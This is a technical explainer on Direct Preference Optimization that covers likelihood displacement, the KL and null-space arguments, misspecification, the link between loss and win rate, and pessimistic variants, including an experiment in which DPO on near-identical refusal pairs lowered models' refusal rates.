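The probability of a preferred response depends on more than the update from its own pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for how a response's probability should change in one training step. The probability should rise if the response's true chance of winning its comparisons is higher than the chance implied by the policy's reward margins, and fall if the true chance is lower. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer a response but the policy's margin of 2 implies 88%, the response's probability should fall, which would correct the policy's overconfidence.

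However, the rule does not account for most likelihood displacement. When a preferred response appears in only one pair, its recorded winning rate is 100%, and every finite margin implies a lower rate. Its likelihood should therefore always rise, but it did not always do so in the single-prompt experiments. This is because Kim and colleagues' formula includes the response's own squared gradient, $g_w\cdot g_w$, but no product between the gradients of different responses, as if each response had its own parameters.

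Kim and colleagues tested what happens when responses share parameters. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as the rule predicts. A third response, similar in meaning to the preferred one, also became noticeably more likely. After one step on the full set of pairs, many of the preferred responses had become less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to each pair affecting the responses in other pairs. For example, if a preferred response gains 1 unit from its own pair but loses 0.03 units from each of 50 other pairs whose dispreferred responses resemble it, it ends up 0.5 units lower.

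Guo and colleagues add a reason why the drift tends to be downwards. After pre-training and SFT, both responses in a pair are far more probable than meaningless text, so changes that erase some of what the model learned will usually lower their probabilities. The fading training signal then does little to raise them again.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could defeat the purpose of training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained them to refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type. The researchers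 trained on 85% of the data and kept the rest for testing.

Since the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore resembled "No" against "Never". DPO reduced the loss, but it also reduced the refusals:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

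These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half, even though no non-refusal was labelled as better than a refusal. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. The high-scoring pairs mostly contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on a separate set of responses, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, also avoided both the displacement and the loss of refusals.

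Pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as expected. Pairs with two non-refusals also lowered it, which doesn't fit the simplest explanation, because these pairs contain no refusal for training to make less likely. The experiment is strong evidence that near-identical pairs can undo safety training, but weaker evidence about exactly how the probability moves.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that this happens generally, and they note that DPO often improves models without any such precaution. For example, the safety scores of Apertus 1.5 rose after preference training. Its fixed dataset probably contained fewer pairs of near-identical responses, because the two responses in a pair usually came from different models.

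### Why some decline is expected after SFT

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues defend falling probabilities with an argument from earlier work. If SFT has trained the reference policy on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly what the reference policy itself would write. Averaging over them is then much like averaging over samples from the reference policy:

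$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses is minus a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's responses instead. If the reference gives two responses 50% each and the policy gives the better one 90% and the worse one 10%, the average log-ratio is 0.5 × 0.59 − 0.5 × 1.61, or −0.51 nats. It would be the same if the policy had moved towards the worse response and given that one 90%.

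Rafailov and colleagues compared the average implicit reward of held-out preferred responses with the quality of summaries written by Pythia models, as judged by GPT-4. As this average fell, win rates first rose and then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The first conclusion follows from the results. The second is true only in a limited sense. If the approximation holds, any change to the policy lowers the average, so the decline would accompany improvement without causing it.

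This argument applies only when the preferred responses are typical of the reference policy. If other models wrote them and SFT used different data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses can rise.

A weaker version holds when the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair, as in the refusal experiment. The average log-ratio over *all* the responses, preferred and dispreferred, is then −KL, at least on new pairs that the policy has not memorised. With an average reward margin of $m$, this gives:

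$$\text{average implicit reward of preferred responses} = \frac{m}{2} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The preferred responses become more likely as long as the policy achieves its margin without moving far, and less likely once the second term exceeds the first. If the rewards of policies A, B and C were averages over such pairs, they would imply divergences of 5, 15 and 70 nats. A developer who trains on self-generated pairs can therefore use the two logged rewards to estimate how far the policy has moved, which the loss does not show.

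The KL argument and the similarity argument are compatible. KL divergence predicts how much probability typical responses lose on average, but not which responses gain it. Whether the drop is harmful depends on which responses those are.

### When the preferred response is worse than the model's own

A decline in the preferred response's probability can also be desirable. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset score 8 out of 10 for quality and the dispreferred ones 6, while the model already writes responses that score 9. Making the preferred responses more likely could then make the model worse. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and argues that it is realistic. The paper estimates that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

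They designed two losses that control the direction of change. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards, these are:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the dispreferred response's more. Both losses start at 0 and approach −1, so their values can't be compared with those of a DPO loss.

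The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The next table shows how many percentage points the score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, changed at the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | APO-zero | APO-down | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model, usually weaker | From another model | +0.80 | +2.70 | +1.10 |
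| The model's own, chosen by a judge | The model's own | +4.65 | +3.65 | +4.00 |
| The model's own, revised by GPT-4 Turbo | The same response before revision | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.55 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | The model's own | −1.70 | −6.50 | −5.00 |

When the preferred responses were mostly worse than the model's own, lowering the likelihood of both responses worked best, and when they were better, raising the likelihood of the preferred response worked best. On a later version of the benchmark, each of the first three rows had the same top-scoring loss as before, but with a smaller lead. For instance, APO-zero's lead over DPO on the revised responses fell from 7.1 points to 0.9.

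The last row shows that making the preferred response more likely is not always enough, even when a stronger model wrote it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the paired responses had too many irrelevant differences, such as in style, which the loss rewards as much as relevant ones.

DPO does not fix whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely. On held-out pairs, it first resembled APO-zero, with relatively high rewards, and later resembled APO-down. A `rewards/chosen` value that is positive early in a run may therefore turn negative later.

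### The preferred response's reward as a guide to checkpoints

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found that the sign of this reward was useful for choosing between DPO runs. The model, Qwen3.5 9B, acted as a customer-service agent that looks up records and changes bookings with software tools. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, located the turn where they diverged, and used the two actions as a preference pair. This gave 161 pairs. Tang then trained with 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps, and tested each on 375 tasks. The paper tabulates three of them:

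| β | Learning rate | Steps | Reward of preferred actions | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

A developer who chose by margin or reward accuracy would have picked the worst of the three, whereas the reward of the preferred actions ranked all three correctly. Tang reports the same pattern across all 16 combinations, with the agent improving when this reward was positive and forgetting when it was negative.

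The evidence comes from one model and few pairs, without error bars, and the test tasks were the same ones that supplied the pairs. The two failed runs in the table also trained for longer, so the negative reward may be a sign of too much training. The best run's reward of +0.03 is so close to zero that a slightly different sample of pairs could have changed its sign.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Rafailov and colleagues, whose win rates improved while the same kind of reward was falling. A forum post has many good summaries, so a policy can assign less probability to the recorded one and still write well. An agent that must cancel a reservation often has only one correct next action, so probability taken from that action goes mostly to wrong ones. A negative reward is therefore a stronger warning for tool calls,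 short factual answers and fixed formats than for open-ended writing.

### Remedies and their costs

Similar pairs can be filtered out by their CHES scores, which take only one pass of the model over the dataset to compute. But in the refusal experiment the filter had to discard at least 85% of the pairs, and Razin and colleagues did not test whether such filtering helps ordinary instruction following. Similar pairs can also be valuable. Of the four datasets, the one with responses revised by GPT-4 Turbo had the greatest word overlap between preferred and dispreferred versions, and it produced the largest gain when the loss explicitly raised the probability of the preferred response. Under DPO, the same pairs gave almost no gain on the same version of the benchmark.

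Adding a cross-entropy loss on the preferred responses raises their probabilities again. This prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. It would be the wrong remedy for a dataset whose preferred responses are worse than the model's own, because it trains the model to imitate the worse responses.

DPO-Shift weakens the push on the dispreferred response by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1 before calculating the margin. The loss then rises if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. With $f$ at 0.95, for example, policy A's loss is 0.136 and policy C's is 0.184. The drawback is a smaller reward margin, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that reward accuracy fell as they lowered $f$.

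DPO-Shift also shows that the probability of the preferred responses can be a poor guide to chat quality. On UltraFeedback test data, the DPO model's perplexity on preferred responses was 19.0, compared with 4.5 for DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.95 (cross-entropies of 2.94 and 1.50 nats per token). Yet DPO-Shift with that setting scored no better than DPO on MT-Bench. A Llama model scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with DPO, and a Qwen model scored 6.88 with both. DPO had raised the Llama model's score from 5.64 after SFT.

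Other settings of DPO-Shift did better. Seven of the 16 beat DPO on Llama and three did on Qwen, but picking the best of 16 results overstates the benefit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report higher win rates over DPO, but for that comparison they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps such answers likely.

Guo and colleagues' Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) anchors each labelled response separately by adding a comparison with a single "hyper response", which represents every response not in the data. In the version closest to DPO, this comparison is labelled a tie. The hyper response holds nearly all the probability under both the trained and reference policies, so its log-ratio stays close to zero, and the tie discourages large changes in the labelled response's probability in either direction.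 On such a tie, policy C's reward of −6 would give a loss of 3.00, compared with 0.724 for policy A's reward of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.693.

When Guo and colleagues trained a Pythia model on HH-RLHF, response length and win rate stayed steady under PRO, while DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell. On a Mistral model, PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 5.52, each at its best β.

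PRO adds a setting, α, that can need careful tuning. When the researchers tested a version for single responses with 99% of the desirable examples removed, the win rate was 5.57% with the initial settings and 57.21% after they adjusted α. The hyper response also fixes only the total probability of the unlabelled responses, so probability can still move among them, for example from an unrecorded refusal to an unrecorded harmful answer. Guo and colleagues consider this a smaller risk because most unlabelled responses start out extremely improbable, but a model that complies with a quarter of unsafe requests already gives harmful answers substantial probability.

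## Whether a lower loss must mean a better model

A policy can reach a low DPO loss while ranking pairs wrongly or making the preferred responses less likely. Yet DPO comes with a proof that links its loss to the quality of the policy, and anyone who takes a converged loss as a sign of alignment is relying on that proof. It has four premises:

1. The labels follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward scores capture what the developer wants.
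2. The preference pairs cover the responses that the trained model will write.
3. The model can represent the best policy.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

If all four hold, the trained policy is the best one for that reward under the KL penalty. To see why, suppose that annotators choose one response over another with probability $p$, and that the policy's log-ratios imply a probability $q$. The expected loss on the pair is

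$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the labels, the lowest loss possible given that labels disagree, and the KL term measures how far the implied label probabilities $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. The loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, and the difference between the two implicit rewards then equals the true reward difference. If a chain of pairs connects all the responses to a prompt, this determines every reward difference between them, and only one policy matches them all.

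For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and β is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. To match the labels on A and B, the policy must make A 2.72 times as likely as B. To match the labels on B and C, it must make B 5.44 times as likely as C, because the reference already made B twice as likely. The only probabilities that satisfy both conditions are 69.7%, 25.6% and 4.7%, which the formula for $\pi^*$ also gives.

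### Labels that push the margin without limit

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call reward scores an approximation, because they replace comparisons between two responses with a separate score for each. The Bradley–Terry model restricts the strength of preferences as well as their order. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy* in which 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The model then requires about 78% to prefer A to C. If only 65% do, no scores fit all three percentages, and the policy with the lowest loss is a compromise between them.

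How well the Bradley–Terry assumption fits depends on the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath trained two kinds of model to predict a judge's labels. One scored each response separately, as Bradley–Terry requires, and the other read both responses together. Separate scoring was more accurate on OpenAssistant (82.8% compared with 80.5%), where each prompt's responses have a single overall ranking, but less accurate on HH-RLHF (81.4% compared with 85.2%).

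Unanimous labels cause a different problem, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 100% requires an infinite reward difference. So when all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and it approaches zero only as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero. This happens at every value of β. The table shows the probability of the dispreferred response when there are only two responses and the reference policy gives each 50%.

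| DPO loss | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.105 | 44.5% | 10% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 38.7% | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 28.5% | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |

A larger β slows the policy's movement away from the reference but does not stop it, whereas the ideal policy stops at a finite margin. If 90% of people prefer one response, that margin is 2.20, which gives a loss of 0.105 when the recorded label matches the majority. A lower loss on that pair means that the policy has moved further from the reference than the KL penalty justifies. A loss near zero across a whole dataset can therefore mean that the KL penalty has failed to restrain the policy, unless people are almost unanimous.

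RLHF can avoid this problem if its reward model has bounded scores. If reward differences cannot exceed 5, for example, the ideal log-ratios differ by at most 5/β nats, so β limits the gap between them. IPO's fixed target has a similar effect.

In practice, training ends long before any margin becomes infinite, and β still has an effect. In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on β for DPO as well as for IPO and SLiC. IPO generally finished closer to the reference under the same setting, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument predicts.

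### Coverage and the null space

In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the A–B and B–C pairs together determined the best policy. If the dataset contains only the A–B pair, many policies minimise the loss, even with unlimited labels. The policy only has to make A 2.72 times as likely as B, so C can have any probability below 1.

| | A | B | C | Expected DPO loss | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
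|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Best policy | 69.7% | 25.6% | 4.7% | 0.582 | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Another minimum | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 0.582 | 0.17 | −0.98 |

The last policy has the lowest possible loss but writes the worst response nine times in ten. Kim and colleagues proved the general result. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability over other responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss.

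The RLHF objective would rule out the last policy because it averages the reward and the KL penalty over responses that the policy itself writes, including C. This works only if the reward model scores C correctly, even though no annotator compared C with another response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count this as RLHF's second approximation, and note that DPO avoids it by having no separate reward model, but that leaves DPO with no information about C.

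Rafailov and colleagues use linear algebra to explain the problem. They write the policy's log-ratios for all possible responses as a vector. Each preference pair becomes a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives the difference between the two log-ratios, and the policy affects the loss on that pair only through this difference.

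Stacking these rows produces a matrix $Q$ with one row per pair and one column per possible response to each prompt. If a change $u$ to the log-ratios satisfies $Qu = 0$, it leaves every margin unchanged, and therefore the loss too. These changes form the null space of $Q$, which is very large because there are far more possible responses than pairs. Some of them move probability from the responses in the data to responses outside it.

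Their simplest example has three responses and two conflicting labels, $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $y_2$ over $y_1$. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability. Every policy that also gives them equal probability then has the lowest possible average loss, 0.693. Examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999). The sequence approaches (0, 0, 1), a policy that produces only the response no one has judged. It never reaches that limit, where the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are undefined because their probabilities are zero.

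Conflicting labels give this example a finite minimum, but the null space does not depend on them and exists with a single label too.

To test whether probability actually moves to unseen responses when the loss allows it, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence. The data contained one preference between two sequences. After SFT on the preferred sequence, they applied DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three methods made both sequences less likely and shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. A network this small is weak evidence about large language models, but the experiment shows that the drift doesn't depend on anything peculiar to them.

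Poor coverage can also leave existing faults in place. Kim and colleagues point out that DPO provides no direct signal about responses that never appear in the data, so a model that already tends to produce bad responses of this kind may continue to do so. They recommend training in rounds, with new responses from the updated model in each round.

### When the model cannot represent the best policy

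The proof assumes the policy can take any distribution over responses for each prompt, which researchers call the tabular setting. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and responses, so it may be unable to express the ideal policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO finds in that case. In statistics, an estimator is misspecified when the truth is not among the candidates it chooses from.

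They proved that minimising the expected DPO loss selects the implicit reward $r$ that solves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{\text{pair}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{\text{pair}}\,\|\,p_{\text{pair}}(r)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, $n_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of labels on a pair, $p^*_{\text{pair}}$ is the true preference probability, and $p_{\text{pair}}(r)$ is the probability that $r$ implies. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the label counts don't matter. Otherwise, the solution is a compromise in which pairs with more labels have more influence.

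In Gopalan and colleagues' example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has only one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely.

Suppose nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. About 73% of them favour the first, and the policy matches this exactly when βθ is 1. For β = 10, the table compares the DPO result with the policy that maximises the RLHF objective using the same single parameter.

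| | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| After DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
| Best under the RLHF objective | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.018 |

In one example, the reference policy gives each of three responses probability 1/3, the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the minimisation is exact. Even though DPO reaches its lowest possible loss, 0.582, the policy is worse than before training. With β = 1, the average reward would fall to 1.85.

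The result depends on an unbalanced dataset. When all three pairs of responses are compared equally often, DPO makes the best response more likely. If the first and second responses are compared as often as the second and third, DPO makes the best response less likely only when the first and third are compared more than about 3.65 times as often as either of those pairs. A developer could therefore collect accurate labels and still get a worse model because of how often they compared each pair.

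It is unclear how much this misspecification matters for large models. A network with billions of parameters can usually fit all the labels in a preference dataset, and Gopalan and colleagues assume that the parameters far outnumber the pairs. The misspecification concerns the reward over all prompts and responses, so it would appear as errors on new text rather than as a high training loss.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty steers the offsets towards changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution, at least while the policy stays close to the reference. The offsets can then account for whatever the policy cannot express. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO on the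 same data. The gain is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of misspecification, since an offset could also compensate for a mistaken label. AuxDPO also makes the loss harder to interpret, because changing the offsets can lower it without any change in the policy.

### Consistency and correspondence

Even if the premises about labels, coverage and representation all hold, the proof applies only to the policy at the minimum. Training minimises the loss on a finite sample and usually ends before reaching even the minimum for that sample, because the learning rate or the weights of the pairs have become tiny. When a developer compares two checkpoints or two runs, both policies are above the minimum, so the proof does not establish which is better.

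Zhang and Ranganath distinguish two properties that a training objective might have. They measure quality by win rate against a fixed comparison model.

- **Win-rate consistency** means that the policy with the best possible value of the objective also has the highest possible win rate.
- **Win-rate correspondence** means that whenever one policy has a better value of the objective than another, it also has a higher win rate.

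An objective with a KL penalty cannot fully satisfy the definition of either correspondence or consistency, because the penalty sacrifices some wins to keep the model near the reference. Zhang and Ranganath therefore relax both definitions. Under regularised correspondence, a better objective value must mean a higher win rate, a smaller divergence from the reference, or both. RLHF has both regularised properties, while DPO has only regularised consistency.

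The next example shows how the correspondence fails. The reference policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and β is 1. This time everyone prefers A to B and B to C, and the dataset contains only the pair A over B. The table compares two policies, P and Q, that training might pass through.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
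| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| Policy P | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.470 | 54% | 0.03 |
| Policy Q | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.223 | 25.5% | 0.75 |

Because the reference gives A and B the same probability and β is 1, the implied probability of the label is A's share of the combined probability of A and B. For P this is 50/80, or 0.625, so the loss is −ln 0.625, or 0.470. For Q it is 20/25, or 0.8, so the loss is 0.223.

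The win rate counts a tie as half a win. Response A beats the reference's B and C and ties with its A, so it wins 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 80% of the time. B wins 40% of the time and C wins 10%. Weighting these rates by P's probabilities gives P a win rate of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 54%. The same calculation gives 25.5% for Q.

Q's loss and win rate are both less than half of P's. Q has also moved much further from the reference, so the example violates the regularised form of correspondence too. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would save Q.

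The SFT loss lacks both properties. Suppose a developer samples pairs from the reference policy in this example and fine-tunes on the preferred response in each pair. The policy with the lowest SFT loss reproduces the distribution of preferred responses: 64% A, 32% B and 4% C. Its win rate is 64.4%, whereas a policy that always wrote A would win 80% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath proved that the improvement over 50% is always twice the variance of the responses' individual win rates, here 2 × 0.072. If a model's responses are all about equally good, this kind of SFT therefore barely raises its win rate, however low the loss becomes.

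### Why fresh samples do not restore correspondence

The loss would rank P and Q correctly if the dataset also contained the pair B over C. On that pair, P's loss would be 0.85 and Q's would be 3.43. Averaged over both pairs, P's loss would be 0.66 and Q's would be 1.83. New comparisons between the current policy's responses and the reference's may not always correct the ranking in this way.

Zhang and Ranganath show that they do not. Sampling from the model once, before training, misses C if the model never writes it then but does after training. Sampling continually from the changing policy fixes this, but a lower loss still need not mean a better model. In their example, 90% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, so under the Bradley–Terry model 93% prefer A to C. The starting policy rarely writes A. The next table compares two policies, R and S, using fresh responses and the true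 preference probabilities, with β set to 1.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss on fresh comparisons | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Policy R | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.686 | 50.9% |
| Policy S | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 77.9% |

These losses and win rates come from applying Zhang and Ranganath's definitions to the probabilities they state. Their paper instead gives losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%. In both sets of figures, the policy with the higher loss has the higher win rate.

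S is the better policy because it usually writes A, which almost everyone prefers. Its loss is still above the starting value, largely because it has made B so unlikely relative to C that its log-ratios imply a 0.4% chance of someone preferring B over C, when the true figure is 60%. Comparisons between B and C therefore have an average loss of 3.31 and, at 10% of all comparisons, add 0.33 to the total loss. The error hardly affects users, who receive B once in a thousand responses.

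The DPO loss measures how accurately the log-ratios predict preferences, whereas the win rate measures how good the generated responses are. The ideal policy's predictions are exactly right, but other policies can improve their predictions without generating better responses, or generate much better responses while their predictions get worse. Zhang and Ranganath also sampled random policies and found similar mismatches when the starting policy gave all three responses the same probability.

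A lower loss does not guarantee a better policy, but the two could still usually go together. The examples above do not show how often a lower loss fails to bring a better policy in real training, so experiments are needed to find out.

Win rate is not a complete measure of alignment quality either. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate and variants of it that rescale the preference probabilities are the only evaluations that both follow the recorded preferences and weight every response by how often the model writes it. Someone concerned with safety might reject weighting by frequency, because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand responses loses at most 0.1 percentage points of win rate for it.

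### Pessimistic variants and their guarantees

Several researchers have responded to the coverage problem by changing DPO so that it avoids responses with little evidence behind them. In this approach, which they call pessimism, training treats a response's reward as near the low end of the plausible range when the data leave it uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, PEPO, and compares its guarantees with those of two earlier ones.

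The guarantees depend on a measure of coverage called a concentrability coefficient. For a single prompt, it compares a policy $\pi_c$ with the distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that produced the responses in the dataset:

$$C(\pi_c)=\sum_{y}\frac{\pi_c(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

If the dataset's responses are 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, a policy that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and one that always writes C has a coefficient of 5. If C instead makes up one response in a million and A and B split the rest equally, the coefficient is about 2 for the policy that always writes A and a million for the one that always writes C.

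Standard DPO's guarantees depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, here a million. Even if A is the best response and the data cover it well, the rarity of C weakens the guarantee, because little stops the policy from drifting towards C. A pessimistic method's guarantee depends only on the coefficient of the policy it is meant to match. If the data cover some good policy well, the trained policy should be nearly as good as that one, even if the data leave out other responses.

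PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each, using a DPO loss with a positive shift added to the margin. The policy therefore needs a smaller margin to reach a given loss. In the theoretical version, the shift is larger when there are fewer labels. It is 0.51 if 7 of 10 labels favour a response and 0.06 if 70 of 100 do.

PEPO generates text by taking the lowest probability that any trained policy gives each response and rescaling these minimums to add up to 1. The full method first adjusts the policies so that their implicit rewards are comparable, a step the example below omits. Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 5% and 75%, and another gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The minimums are 20%, 5% and 10%, which rescale to 57%, 14% and 29%. A probability of 75% under the first policy is not enough to keep C's probability high,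 because the second policy gives it only 10%.

Barla and colleagues proved that, with high probability, PEPO's output falls short of any chosen policy $\pi_c$ by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{N}}$$

The shortfall is measured in the true reward minus the KL penalty. $R$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and responses, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The expression leaves out logarithmic factors. A second bound shrinks faster with $N$ when β is large.

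The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels, bounded rewards and the tabular setting, but it does not require the developer to know how the dataset's responses were produced. The table shows how this differs from the earlier methods, as Barla and colleagues describe them.

| Method | Change to DPO | Assumption about the dataset's responses | Policies that the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | A chi-squared penalty on departures from the reference | They come from the reference policy | General classes |
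| DPO with SFT | An added SFT loss | They cover a known baseline policy well | Convex classes only |
| PEPO | A combination of several policies | None about their source | Tabular only |

Datasets such as UltraFeedback don't meet χPO's assumption about the source of the responses, because their responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot obtain. The proofs for χPO and DPO with SFT also assume that the model can represent the ideal policy, so neither method removes the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe. Barla and colleagues think the most important open question is whether a guarantee is possible for general policies when the data source is unknown.

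PEPO's theorem is also far from practical training. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is more than $10^{510}$ for responses of 100 tokens, so no real dataset could make it small. For responses of this length, the theorem would also require more than 8,000 separately trained policies, whereas Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough to keep their language models stable. In their main experiments, they combined the policies token by token because that was faster, but the proof covers only the method that combines whole responses. It is therefore better to regard the theorem as a reason to expect pessimism to help than as a guarantee about any particular language model.

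## How well loss has tracked measured quality in experiments

Researchers have studied how often a lower DPO loss goes with a better policy by training many policies and comparing each one's loss with the measured quality of its responses. Most of these experiments found a weak or inconsistent relationship, even when the loss was computed on preference pairs held out of training (the validation loss).

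### Seventy DPO runs on five sizes of Qwen3

In October 2026, Mahadik and colleagues published a test on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each size with DPO using all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Each run made one pass through about 259,000 pairs. Further runs with settings around the promising learning rates brought the total to 70.

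After each run, the researchers computed the DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and tested the policy on eleven benchmarks. An AI judge rates chat responses in four of these, and the other seven have fixed answers or rules and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and precise instructions. To put the benchmarks on one scale, they standardised each score against the scores from other settings for the same model size, then averaged the results.

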